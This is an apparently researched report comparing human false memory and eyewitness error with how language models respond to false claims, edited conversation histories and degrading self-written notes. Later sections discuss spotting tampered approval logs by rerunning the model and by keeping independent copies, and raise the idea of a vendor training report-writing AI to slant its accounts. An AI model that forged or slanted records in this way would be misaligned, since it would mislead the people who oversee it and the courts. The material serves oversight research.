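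Blank and Launay's data do not establish that specific warnings work better than vaguer ones. A warning's specificity made no significant difference to people's memory for the original details. It seemed to affect how often they reported the planted details, but not after Blank and Launay excluded one unusual study in which children had overheard adults talking or picked up a rumour from other children. Some kinds of warning appeared in so few studies that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Warnings that mentioned only a possible error were not significantly less effective than the rest, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to write a warning without knowing what is wrong.

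The evidence is better for warnings that come with an explanation. In three studies, the experimenters told participants before the test why they had planted false details and how the experiment worked, and no significant misinformation effect remained. Blank and Launay call this enlightenment. They suggest that people who know they may remember two conflicting answers will look for both and check where each came from, instead of settling for the first that comes to mind. An explanation may also make people more cooperative, whereas just telling them that somebody misled them may only make them sceptical. But there were only three studies, and Blank was an author of two. Under stricter statistical assumptions, the advantage over other warnings fell just short of significance.

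A comparable warning for an AI summary would explain how such summaries go wrong. It could tell readers that the model tends to add plausible details, and ask them whether they remember each point from the document or only from the summary.

Warnings that discredited the source, for example by pointing out that the account of an accident was the driver's own version, worked about as well as other warnings. A "written by AI" label is weaker because it doesn't discredit the source, and it made no significant difference in Sim's summary experiment. Encouraging more distrust may not help much. In about 28 percent of all cases in the product review experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, participants ranked the customer reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had moved them more. They were already sceptical of the summary but did not realise how much it had influenced them. Participants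 made the opposite mistake in only about 5 percent of cases.

Warning people before they read the false text also works. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024) used brain imaging to study why. In a 1982 test by Greene, Flynn and Loftus, a mild warning about the police cadet reduced the misinformation effect only if it came before people read his report. Blank and Launay excluded such warnings as impractical for witnesses, but they are easy to provide with AI output, because the software can show a warning before it displays a summary.

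Explanations can also help models. Claude Opus 4.5 became better at recognising invented earlier replies when the question explained how prefills work. Napa and colleagues warned open models that their reasoning might have been edited, but those models usually improved very little.

### Warnings about one's own choices

Warnings did much less for people whose own choices had been swapped. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 119 people, most of them psychology students, watched four films of minor crimes. After each film, they tried to pick the culprit from six photographs or said he was not among them. Two days later, they had to explain their decisions as if to a judge. For two of the films, the experimenters showed participants a face they had not chosen.

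Before seeing any of these faces, one group read a warning that procedural errors can occur when eyewitnesses identify suspects. A second group read the same warning after explaining all four decisions. A third group, also at that point, read a longer version about a trial in which the wrong person stands accused because of such an error. A fourth group read no warning. The experimenters then asked everyone whether anything had seemed strange, and afterward told them that some people had seen wrong faces and asked if they were among them. The published odds correspond to roughly the following detection rates.

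| Group | Noticed at once | Noticed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Warned before | 30% | 61% |
| Warned after | 14% | 68% |
| Warned after, with explanation | 14% | 50% |
| No warning | 19% | 65% |

None of the warnings significantly changed the final rate compared with no warning. The people warned in advance immediately noticed more swaps than either group warned later, but not significantly more than the group that was never warned. That last comparison uses only one of the three groups that had received no warning when the wrong faces appeared. Together, those three groups noticed about 15 percent of the swaps, half the rate of the group warned in advance, so the advance warning probably did help people notice swaps immediately.

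That advantage is useful because someone who objects immediately can stop a wrong record before it enters a training set or a published report. The final rates are less relevant to practice because more than half of all detections came only after the experimenters had revealed that some faces were wrong, and a reviewer doesn't normally get such a hint. The paper suggests that this hint was a stronger warning than any of the three, and may have hidden differences between them.

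The explained warning did worst, the opposite of what Blank and Launay's analysis would predict. But it explained only an imagined court case, not the real manipulation. The paper also suggests that people trust a statement more when they think it is their own. If so, participants have to weigh a warning about errors in general against their belief that they chose this face.

A drop in confidence may reveal more than a warning does. Participants rated their confidence right after each identification and again when they saw the face they had supposedly chosen. Average confidence fell from 69 to 44 percent when the face had been swapped, but only from 71 to 66 percent when it had not. Asking reviewers to rate their confidence in a recorded decision again might therefore expose wrong records that nobody objects to. But these averages include participants who noticed the swap, so they do not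 show how far confidence fell among those who did not.

### Training people to ask where a memory came from

In Lindsay and Johnson's experiment, asking people about the source of their memories removed the misinformation effect. Unlike a warning, such a question doesn't require anyone to suspect that the information is false. Researchers have since tried a more general method called sensitisation. They teach people that memories can come from outside sources, or that false memories exist, without telling them which of their own memories are suspect.

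Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) studied false memories of entire childhood events in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*. They asked students' parents for plausible events that had never happened, such as getting lost or being in a car accident. Over three interviews, interviewers suggested two of these events to each student alongside two real ones. *Unringing the bell* (2024) explains that some students heard only that their parents had supplied the events (the mild procedure), while with others the interviewers also used guided imagery, praised any details they offered and urged them to try harder (the strong procedure). By the third interview, 27 percent had false memories under the mild procedure and 56 percent under the strong one.

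The team then tried to reverse the false memories over two more sessions. In the first, the interviewer pointed out that a memory can come from photographs or family stories. In the second, a new interviewer explained that interviews about memory can inadvertently create false ones. False memories fell to about 15 and 25 percent, their levels at the first interview. True memories changed less. A year later, after the researchers had told the students the truth, only 5 percent still had the false memories.

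An interviewer could use sensitisation in a real case because it does not require anyone to know which events are false. It did not remove every false report, since the rates at the first interview were already well above zero. But it at least halved the number under strong suggestion, and apparently did little harm to true memories.

Educational videos about memory seem to protect people less than direct warnings, which raised accuracy by about 12 points in Blank and Launay's analysis. Bücken and colleagues report that Spearing and others showed people such a video after misleading them about a mock crime. Those who saw it answered about 64 percent of the questions on falsified details correctly, compared with 59 percent of those who watched a video about musical instruments. In a second experiment, the figures were 62 and 56 percent. In a study by Szpitalak's team, misled people who watched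 a three-minute film about memory errors gave on average one more correct answer. Unlike some warnings, neither the video nor the film made people worse at reporting what was true.

Bücken and colleagues then tested whether training would help people resist a false record of their own answers. As in the swimming-trunks study, they gave participants a list of childhood events that the participants had supposedly confirmed a week earlier, including one they had denied. Participants rated how much they believed in and remembered each event, and tried to imagine it. Of the 294 people in this session, 18.4 percent reported believing or remembering the false event.

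The next day, half of the participants received training more demanding than a video. They learned about memory sources and false memories, then did three exercises with feedback on their mistakes. In one, they separated what they had seen in a film of a theft from what a witness had claimed. In another, they watched a film of a family out walking, imagined a dog with them, and later tried to recall whether the dog had been in the film. The other half learned about music and the brain and played Tetris.

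The training made no difference. Afterwards, 25.5 percent of the trained group and 25.2 percent of the others accepted the false event. Both figures were higher than the day before. The team had set a 15-point reduction in detailed false reports as the smallest worthwhile benefit, and the sample was large enough to rule out a reduction of that size.

Bücken and colleagues suggest that false memories of this kind may be especially hard to correct. One possible reason is that 28 of the 35 trained participants who accepted the false event believed it had happened but did not claim a matching memory of it. Someone who thinks "I don't remember this, but I confirmed it last week" is drawing a reasonable conclusion from a false record rather than confusing two sources, and learning about false memories gives them no reason to question the record. In Oeberst's study, by contrast, the interviewers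 identified the family's stories as the likely source of the error and returned to the disputed events in person. The experiments also differed in length and in how strongly the researchers had suggested the events, so the false record may not be the only reason for the different outcomes.

Source training is therefore more likely to protect people who review AI output from errors in a summary than from errors in a log of their own decisions. To guard against a wrong log, they need a second copy of the record, stored where the software that displays the log cannot change it.

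### Recalling the event before the false version

Witnesses usually describe what happened before they hear much about it from others. Recalling something generally strengthens the memory, so Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, expected early recall to protect people from misinformation. They showed 36 students an episode of the television series *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about it, including what a terrorist had used to knock out a flight attendant, while the others played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, everyone listened to a recap that got eight of the 24 details wrong. It might replace the terrorist's hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag.

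On the final test, students who had answered the questions beforehand were about 20 percentage points more likely to report the false details. The same effect appeared in 60 older adults. Researchers later called it retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

A third experiment helps explain this. In its final test, people had to write down everything they remembered in answer to each question, whatever the source. Those who had taken the early test recalled 21 percentage points more of the false details, but they recalled the true versions about as often as the others (54 against 52 percent). The early test had mainly helped them learn the false version. Someone who has just tried to remember the syringe is likely to listen more closely when the recap reaches that moment. The review *Retrieval practice enhances new learning* describes this as one case of a general pattern in which taking a test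 improves learning of whatever comes next.

Chan and colleagues also suspected that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to disrupt. Among people who had taken the early test, recall of the truth was nine points lower for details that the recap contradicted than for details it left vague. People who had not taken the test showed no such loss. The researchers call this evidence tentative because a well-learned false answer might simply interfere with recall of the true one.

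The effect of an early test depended on when the final test was given. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, repeated the procedure with 132 students tested in a single session and another 132 who returned for the final test after 48 hours. In the single session, people who had taken the early test reported 34 percent of the false details, compared with 23 percent for those who had not. After 48 hours this difference had disappeared, and people who had taken the early test answered 60 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 46 percent for those who had not.

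A plausible explanation is that early recall draws attention to the false details, which makes them come to mind easily for a while, but also strengthens the original memory for longer. This may not always hold, since a 2011 experiment by Chan and Langley still found more false reports among people tested early when the final test came a week later. Thomas and colleagues point out that those participants heard the recap at a fixed speed, whereas theirs read it at their own pace and had time to think about it. Across the whole literature, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* finds no significant effect of early testing.

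Two changes seem to make early recall safer. One is to warn people about the recap and tell them to distinguish it from the original event. In a 2010 experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, this eliminated the extra suggestibility, and people who had taken the early test then remembered the event better than those who had not. The other is to ask for a free account instead of answers to specific questions. Chan and colleagues suspect that this increases suggestibility less, because witnesses may never mention the details that are later falsified, so those details do not stand out in the recap. The Self-Administered Interview, which Gabbert and colleagues introduced in 2009, collects detailed free accounts from witnesses who may otherwise wait weeks for a formal interview.

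A third group in Thomas and colleagues' study took no early test but read a version of the recap that printed the sentences containing the tested details in red and underlined the details, whether true or false. In the single session, this group reported 33 percent of the false details, almost as many as the group that had taken the early test. After two days, they were no more misled than the standard group, but they didn't gain the accuracy that early recall had produced. Highlighting the key points of an AI summary could make its errors more memorable in the same way, unless readers can see from the marks which points to doubt.

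### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers often have to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This puts them in a similar position to Chan's students after the early test. They have just answered a question and are about to read another answer to it, probably with more attention than they would otherwise give it. If that answer is wrong, they may remember it better an hour later than if they hadn't answered first, so recording their own judgement doesn't guarantee that they won't be misled.

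Chan's students took the final test without seeing their first answers, but a reviewer who follows the rule can keep theirs. Rereading the written judgement before making a final decision protects the reviewer even if the act of recalling does not. That is also a good time to warn them about the AI's text. Because people readily accept false records of their own answers, the judgement has to be stored where neither the model nor the software that displays its output can access it.

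The product review experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues gives some idea of how well people keep to an early judgement. Participants rated each product from its description before they read anything else. The AI summary still moved their attitudes by an average of 0.64 points on the five-point scale. Because everyone gave a first rating, the experiment can't show whether the summary would have moved them further if they hadn't.

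Reading the original reviews before the summary reduced the summary's influence, but mostly when the summary was negative. The published estimates imply that a negative summary shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points when people read it before the reviews and by 0.6 when they read it afterwards. A positive summary shifted them by only 0.3 and 0.2, perhaps because most people already liked the products. People who check a model's work often worry more about a summary that makes the work look better than it is, and reading order made little difference for positive summaries. The experiment also measured opinions, not accuracy, so a smaller shift does not necessarily mean better judgement.

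Other ways of slowing people down have shown promise. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce overreliance on it. But these steps take time, and reading every original first uses up much of the time the summary was supposed to save. In the experiment with YouTube videos, a deceptive assistant reduced accuracy far less among people who had watched the relevant passage, but many chose not to watch it.

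Wang, Goyal and colleagues suggest linking each claim in a summary to the reviews that support it, as some search engines already do. This would make individual claims easier to check, but it would not reveal what the summary left out, because only claims in the summary would have links.

Something similar to deciding first also works on models. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice much less often when it could see its own first answer, and several of Wu's judges were better at rejecting a false claim about their verdict if they had also written down their reasons. The drawback is that a model may stick with a mistake, as Gemma sometimes did when researchers presented a wrong answer as its own.

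### Telling a model where each passage came from

People have to infer where a memory came from, but a developer can write the source beside each passage in a model's context window. Models respond to this information. Gemma held less firmly to a first answer when the label credited that answer to another model, and a false claim misled ChatGPT more when presented as a research paper than as a Twitter post.

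Both results show that a source label can change how much weight a model gives to a text, but neither experiment tested whether accurate labels help a model reject false claims. The results also show that labels can be abused, since anyone who can make a rumour look like a research paper can make it more persuasive. In an edited chat history, the "assistant" label on the altered text is false. A label protects the model only if whoever supplies the text cannot also write the label. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute, because the models that Singh and colleagues tested could not tell a change to their activations from a change to the prompt.

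A convincing trial would present the same false passage with an accurate label, a misleading label and no label. It would also include true passages, because a model that learns to distrust everything marked "retrieved from the web" would show a version of the tainted truth effect. Researchers should ask separately what the passage claims and what the model takes to be true, so that they don't mistake faithful reporting of a document for belief in it.

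The table compares the protections and lists the main questions that the experiments described here leave open.

| Protection | Evidence in people | Evidence in models | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a text | Cuts the gap between falsified and other details from 23 to 8 points, with a possible small loss of true details | Explaining prefills helped Claude, while alerts barely helped several open models | Whether warnings pay off when few details are false |
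| Warning about one's own recorded choice | Faster objections, but no more of them in total | Claude caught more invented replies after an explanation | Whether a sharper warning would cause false alarms |
| Source questions and training | Reversed many implanted memories, but failed against a false record of people's own answers | Models often can't identify the source of a disturbance | Whether training helps people who review AI summaries |
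| Early recall | More false details reported in the same session, better accuracy after two days | Written reasons helped several judges reject false claims about their verdicts | Free accounts compared with specific questions |
| Deciding or reading the original first | Negative summaries had less influence after the reviews, positive ones about the same | A visible first answer resists pressure but can preserve errors | Whether final judgements become more accurate |
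| Source labels | "Written by AI" made no significant difference | Labels change how firmly a model keeps an answer | Whether accurate labels reduce errors without making models reject true text |

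## Evidence from police work and courts

Participants in the experiments described so far had little to lose from a mistake. A real witness may have faced a robber with a gun, may wait months to testify, and can send somebody to prison. Police and court records come from cases with these stakes and delays, but they rarely establish who committed the crime. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, point out that researchers who stage a crime can count the wrong identifications, but police investigating a real one don't know whether their suspect is guilty.

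### Mistaken witnesses in exoneration records

The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) reports that witnesses had identified the wrong person in 190 of these cases, or 76 percent. The number of DNA exonerations has since passed 375, and the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) puts the share involving mistaken identification at about 70 percent. The share is lower among exonerations of all kinds. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists mistaken identification in 38 of the 147 exonerations in 2024, or 26 percent.

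Each of these percentages is the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a mistaken witness, not the share of all identifications that were wrong. The gap between 76 and 26 percent doesn't show that witnesses have improved, because the share also depends on the kinds of cases counted. DNA is especially useful in sexual assaults by strangers, where the victim has often identified somebody. The 2024 list includes 17 Texas drug cases tied to the misconduct of one Houston narcotics officer.

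Nobody knows how many identifications witnesses make, but the National Academies cite an estimate that police may use them in tens of thousands of cases a year. Dividing 38 by, say, 30,000 gives about one in 800, but this is not an error rate either, because a wrong identification can also end in dropped charges, an acquittal or a conviction that courts never overturn.

The records are more useful for showing how a mistake developed. After a stranger attacked a 16-year-old girl, police showed her six photographs, including one of Uriah Courtney. She said his was "most similar" but she was "not sure", and put her confidence at 60 percent. At the trial she said she was sure and would never forget his face. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA from her clothing excluded him and pointed to a man who lived near the scene.

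### Why police should test a witness only once

In *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (2021), John Wixted, Gary Wells, Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon Garrett recommend that police never repeat an identification procedure with the same witness and suspect. A lineup usually has one suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. As the witness compares each face with their memory of the culprit, they form a new memory of that face. When they see the suspect again, he looks more familiar, even if he is innocent.

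The witness may then attribute this familiarity to the crime. This failure of source monitoring can happen even if nobody has told the witness anything false. The familiarity also tends to raise the witness's confidence. The rule therefore also applies in court, where a witness identifies a defendant whose face they have already studied in a lineup.

A summary by the Association for Psychological Science describes the case of Charles Don Flores, whom a Texas court sentenced to death for murder. The main witness did not identify him in the first lineup but confidently identified him at trial. Wixted and his colleagues argue that her evidence points towards his innocence, because only the first test of her memory counts.

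Early warnings of this kind are common in the exoneration records. Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of his 190 cases. In 91 of those 161 (57 percent), the witness had at first been unsure, had picked someone else or nobody, or had not seen the culprit's face. Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a larger analysis that Wixted published in 2025. His team found reports of the witness's first identification in 208 exonerations, and only 18 of the witnesses had confidently picked the wrong person at that stage.

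Every case in that analysis involved a mistake, so the analysis can't show how often confident witnesses are right. Berkowitz and colleagues also object that Garrett's information about early doubts comes from trial testimony. Only four of the 161 cases had complete recordings of the identification procedure. Witnesses may have misremembered how sure they had been, and lawyers did not always ask. The argument for recording confidence at the time therefore relies partly on later recollection, which such records are meant to replace.

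There is also some evidence that a second lineup has some value. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found that more confident witnesses were still more accurate in the second lineup. But the experimenters used the same fillers in both lineups, which would have made both the fillers and the suspect more familiar.

### How much a confident first answer is worth

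Researchers can use filler picks to estimate witnesses' accuracy without knowing who is guilty. If the suspect is innocent and nothing makes him stand out, a mistaken witness should pick him no more often than any one of the fillers. In a lineup of one suspect and five fillers, that means about one pick of an innocent suspect for every five picks of a filler.

Wixted and Mickes reanalysed 348 lineups from robbery investigations in Houston. The officers who ran them did not know which person was the suspect, and witnesses rated their confidence immediately. The table shows the result of applying the one-in-five rule to the published counts, on the assumption that every filler pick came from a lineup with an innocent suspect. Some of those picks must have come from lineups that included the culprit, so the last column is a cautious estimate.

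| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Innocent suspects expected | Suspects who were guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 54 | 10.8 | 28% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 6.6 | 76% |
| High | 71 | 17 | 3.4 | 95% |

Wixted and Mickes used a more elaborate model, in which each face produces a memory signal and the witness needs a stronger signal to express high confidence. They estimate that about 97 percent of the suspects whom witnesses identified with high confidence would be guilty if half of all lineups contained the culprit. In Houston, by the same model, only 35 percent did. If p is that share, and witnesses confidently pick a fraction g of guilty suspects and a fraction i of innocent ones, the share of confident identifications that are correct is

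pg / [pg + (1 − p)i]

If p = 0.5, a result of 97 percent means that g is about 32 times i. With the same ratio and p = 0.35, the result falls to 95 percent, which matches the table.

A laboratory study by Ayala and others, with 6,230 participants and a similar procedure, also found that about 97 percent of confident identifications were correct. Participants seemed to know when they had seen too little. At a simulated distance of 10 feet from the culprit, 33 percent confidently identified a suspect. At 210 feet, fewer than 3 percent did, and 89 percent of those identifications were correct. But in another experiment with a hard task, only 63 percent of the confident identifications at the longest distance were correct, although there were just 19.

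In the experiment with YouTube videos, people's confidence did not reveal their errors, but they rated it after the AI assistant had given them false answers. In the lineup studies, witnesses rated their confidence when they made their first identification, before police or lawyers could influence them.

Witnesses may still have been subject to other influences earlier, such as seeing the suspect's picture on social media. The one-in-five rule would then underestimate the number of innocent people picked. Wixted and Mickes looked for such a bias by letting their model treat innocent suspects as more familiar than fillers, but this did not improve the fit. They had shown that the model can detect bias in simulated sets of at least 100,000 decisions, but 348 real lineups provide a much weaker test.

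Berkowitz and colleagues present evidence that memory errors often begin before the lineup. By July 2019, the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 703 cases with a mistaken eyewitness. In 321 of them, a witness's memory first led police to suspect the person, for example because a victim thought she saw her attacker in the street. Berkowitz and colleagues also cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60 percent of the time when they were completely confident.

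Loftus and Garrett helped write both this critique and the test-once paper, so the two positions are closer than they may sound. According to both papers, early doubt is a warning and courtroom certainty is unreliable. The papers differ on how far a court should trust high initial confidence on its own when nobody can be sure what the witness saw or heard beforehand.

### Police reports drafted by AI

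Some US police officers now begin their reports with a draft written by AI. The best-known tool is Draft One, sold by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The software turns the audio from an officer's camera into a first draft, which the officer must review and finalise, according to *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on such tools by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI this way.

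The officer is both the witness and the reviewer. She saw the event and then reads an account of it that may contain errors, as participants do in a misinformation experiment. When she signs the report, it becomes her own statement, and she may reread it before testifying months later. Any error she missed is then a false record of what she said and could distort her testimony, as altered answers distorted participants' memories in Cochran's experiment.

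The controlled experiment with AI summaries covers only part of this situation, because its participants had watched a short clip and never signed anything. An officer took part in the event and may be able to replay the video, so she may well catch more errors. But software that works from audio has no direct access to what she saw, so it has to leave out visual details or infer them from what people said, and she has to notice any omissions or mistakes.

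In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report described the officer turning into a frog because a camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The department kept using AI but added more review. One anecdote is little evidence of how often drafts are wrong, and anyone would catch this mistake. SmarterArticles is more concerned about plausible errors, such as a report that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he actually reached "toward" it. The change could help to justify a shooting, and an officer who feared a gun might not notice it.

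The figures for time saved come from Axon, which sells Draft One. The company claims that Draft One halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has said the product could free up 25 percent of an officer's time. Tim Cushing of the blog Techdirt, who quotes Smith, argues that nothing suggests the reports are any better. Officers save less time if they carefully check the draft against the video.

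Prosecutors rely on these reports, and the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, has urged caution. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes the tools altogether. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds an argument about vendors' incentives to the ACLU's earlier objections. A company that sells other police equipment may want reports to omit that equipment or show it in a good light, and could train its AI to write them that way. The argument is not evidence that any vendor has done this.

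### What California requires

The digital rights group EFF objects that Draft One obscures which parts of a finished report the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. California's SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, addresses this problem. According to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, California is the first state to require officers to disclose their use of AI in reports. EFF says Utah also has legislation on these tools.

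LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains that every page of an AI-assisted report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part. A California Legislature analysis adds that the officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it used. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the first draft does not count as the officer's statement. Without that rule, an error the officer corrected would be on file as something they had said.

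The disclosure is mainly for lawyers, judges and jurors, since the officer already knows that AI wrote the draft. The signature makes her responsible for the facts, but an officer who has come to remember a false detail would sign in good faith. In a California Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warns that police narratives often "become the default truth".

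Keeping the first draft does more to expose errors, because anyone with access to both versions can see what the officer changed. But they can't tell from the two versions whether she checked an unchanged sentence against her memory or merely skimmed it. The draft also doesn't record what she remembered before reading it. To follow the test-once rule, she could record her memory first, perhaps in a short spoken account before the software displays its text. Because early recall can make errors she reads later more memorable, she would also need to consult that account when she checks the draft.

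No field study described here measured officers' memory after they read an AI-drafted report, so the danger to their memory is inferred from laboratory experiments. A field study could test it without planting errors in real cases. Researchers could randomly assign officers to write some reports themselves and start others from an AI draft, then question them weeks later and check their answers against the video. For the AI-drafted reports, researchers could also check whether an officer's mistakes matched those in the stored first draft. Unlike in lineup studies of real cases, they would know what actually happened, at least for whatever the camera recorded.

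## Differences between a human witness and a language model

A developer can remove an AI-written draft from a language model's conversation and question the model as it was before it read the draft, but nobody can do this with a police officer who has read one. This is one of several differences that limit how far findings about witnesses apply to models, and each affects oversight.

### Reading a record instead of remembering

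People who study a list of words such as "rest", "doze" and "slumber" often recall the word "sleep", although it was not on the list. In Roediger and McDermott's 1995 experiments, people falsely recognized the missing word about as often as they correctly recognized words from the list. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that larger language models almost never make this mistake. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave a similar test to Claude Opus 5.5, which kept its memory as written notes, and it never claimed to have seen the missing word. Zou attributes this to the notes, since a model can't read back a word that nobody wrote down.

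An accurate log prevents most forgetting in a language model. But if someone edits the log, the model loses most of the evidence it could use to object, whereas a witness with a doctored statement still has some memory of the crime.

Many AI agents don't work from a raw log, though. They rewrite their notes as they go, and these can become wrong without any tampering. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it could solve without notes. It updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds it could solve only about half of them. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. Newer agents that managed their own notes also got worse over time. GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent of another set of puzzles without notes, 80 percent at its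 best with them, and 68 percent after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 percent without notes to 58 percent with them, then fell to 48, so its notes still helped somewhat.

Documents can deteriorate in a similar way. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a study by Laban and others in which leading models corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content over a chain of edits.

Zou had Claude rewrite its notes each night from a transcript of the day's conversations, and in some conditions corrupted up to 40 percent of the messages. Like a human witness, the model was more at risk from plausible errors than from absurd ones. Corrupting messages with passages from *Moby-Dick* did little harm. In the one run that Zou checked, Claude had written 112 notes marking content as corrupted and had stored none of the novel. Plausible wrong details, however, reduced later recall from 76 to 60 percent.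 Even when another message still contained the right detail, Claude correctly answered only 40 percent of questions about the corrupted details, compared with 75 percent when the transcript was clean.

An agent may also ignore an accurate record in favour of its own notes. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of GPT-3.5 attempting household tasks in a simulator. In one case, the simulator instructed the agent at every attempt to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but the agent wrote 14 notes in a row about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues then deleted the notes before each attempt at 16 such tasks. The agent solved two on the first attempt, instead of the seventh and eighth, but deleting the notes did not help with the other 14. The later GPT-4o-mini always named the right object, so this error may be mostly a weakness of older models.

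Developers should therefore keep a raw log that programs can add to but not rewrite, and have the model answer questions about its past from that log instead of from its notes.

### Starting again from before the false claim

Police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, because the test itself changes the memory. A developer can restore a model's conversation to the point before a false claim and repeat the question as often as necessary, both with and without the claim. Researchers who study witnesses need two groups of people for that comparison, one that reads the misleading question and one that doesn't.

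Reruns can also help to show whether somebody has altered a log. Suppose a log shows that a model approved a change to a program, and the developer doubts it. She restores the conversation as it stood just before the decision and runs it 100 times, and the model approves the change 4 times. Suppose also that somebody alters 10 percent of such logs, always to "approve". Of 1,000 logs, 100 are then altered and show an approval. Of the other 900, 4 percent, or 36, show a real one. The chance that this log is one of the altered ones is

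0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.74

or about 74 percent. The chance that the model really rejected the change is slightly lower, 71 percent, because it would have approved in 4 of the 100 altered cases anyway.

The answer depends heavily on how common tampering is, which the developer rarely knows. The table shows the chance that the log is altered under different assumptions.

| Approvals in 100 reruns | If 10% of logs are altered | If 1% are altered |
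|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 20% |
| 50 | 18% | 2% |
| 96 | 10% | 1% |

If the model nearly always approves the change, the developer learns almost nothing about tampering from the reruns. If it rarely approves the change, she has good reason to investigate, but she doesn't have proof of tampering.

A count of 4 in 100 is compatible with a true approval rate between about 1.6 and 9.8 percent, which would put the chance of tampering between 53 and 88 percent. More reruns would narrow this range, but even if they established a rate of exactly 4 percent, the chance of tampering would still be 74 percent. Reruns measure how often a model tends to approve, and a model that approves 4 percent of the time will sometimes do so without any tampering.

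An independent copy of the log is better because it records what the model did on this occasion. If the copy shows "reject", the developer doesn't need to guess how common tampering is. But somebody has to make the copy and store it separately before anyone can change the entry.

Reruns can mislead if their sampling settings differ from those of the original decision. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose the original decision was a single token, chosen at a temperature that gave "approve" a 4 percent chance. If the developer sets the temperature to zero, the model will reject the change in all 100 reruns. With zero approvals, the formula gives a 100 percent chance of tampering, although the approval could well have been real.

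Reruns can differ even with identical settings. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can give different answers to the same question at temperature zero. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or type of processors can introduce tiny rounding differences that grow into different chains of thought. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly affects the probabilities of single tokens when they are near 0 or 1, but has a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A decision at the end of a long chain of thought depends on many tokens, so a rate of 4 percent may not be stable even though it is near 0.

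The model itself may also have changed. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) reran 1,998 logged decisions 20 times each, four days after the originals. The provider did not identify a fixed version of the model, so the reruns may not have used the same one.

Missing context can do more damage than any of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that restarts an agent from an earlier step to find which decision caused a failure. An exact restart needs the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the full message history. If the stored conversation lacks a colleague's message that "the tests now pass", the model may reject a change on the rerun that it had sensibly approved, making an unaltered log look forged. If the person who altered the verdict also altered the earlier messages, the reruns will start from false information and may confirm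 the forgery.

Shah's program reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. Developers could measure this on logs they know to be genuine, to see how far they can trust replays of the doubtful log. They also need simulated tools, because an agent that issues real refunds would issue another one in every replay.

### Copies of one model are not independent witnesses

If three strangers who have never spoken to each other describe the same getaway car, their agreement is strong evidence. Agreement between copies of one model is much weaker. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that required rough numerical estimates. For a typical model, the errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. If the correlation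 is ρ, then N answers contain as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. When the copies discussed their answers, the differences between them shrank by 93 percent, but the error they shared hardly changed. An overseer who saw only the final answers would find them impressively unanimous.

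Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that a model's separate answers to the same question vary independently around its usual error on that question. The 100 reruns are therefore still good evidence of how often the model approves the change, but they are hardly better than a single run for judging whether the change deserves approval.

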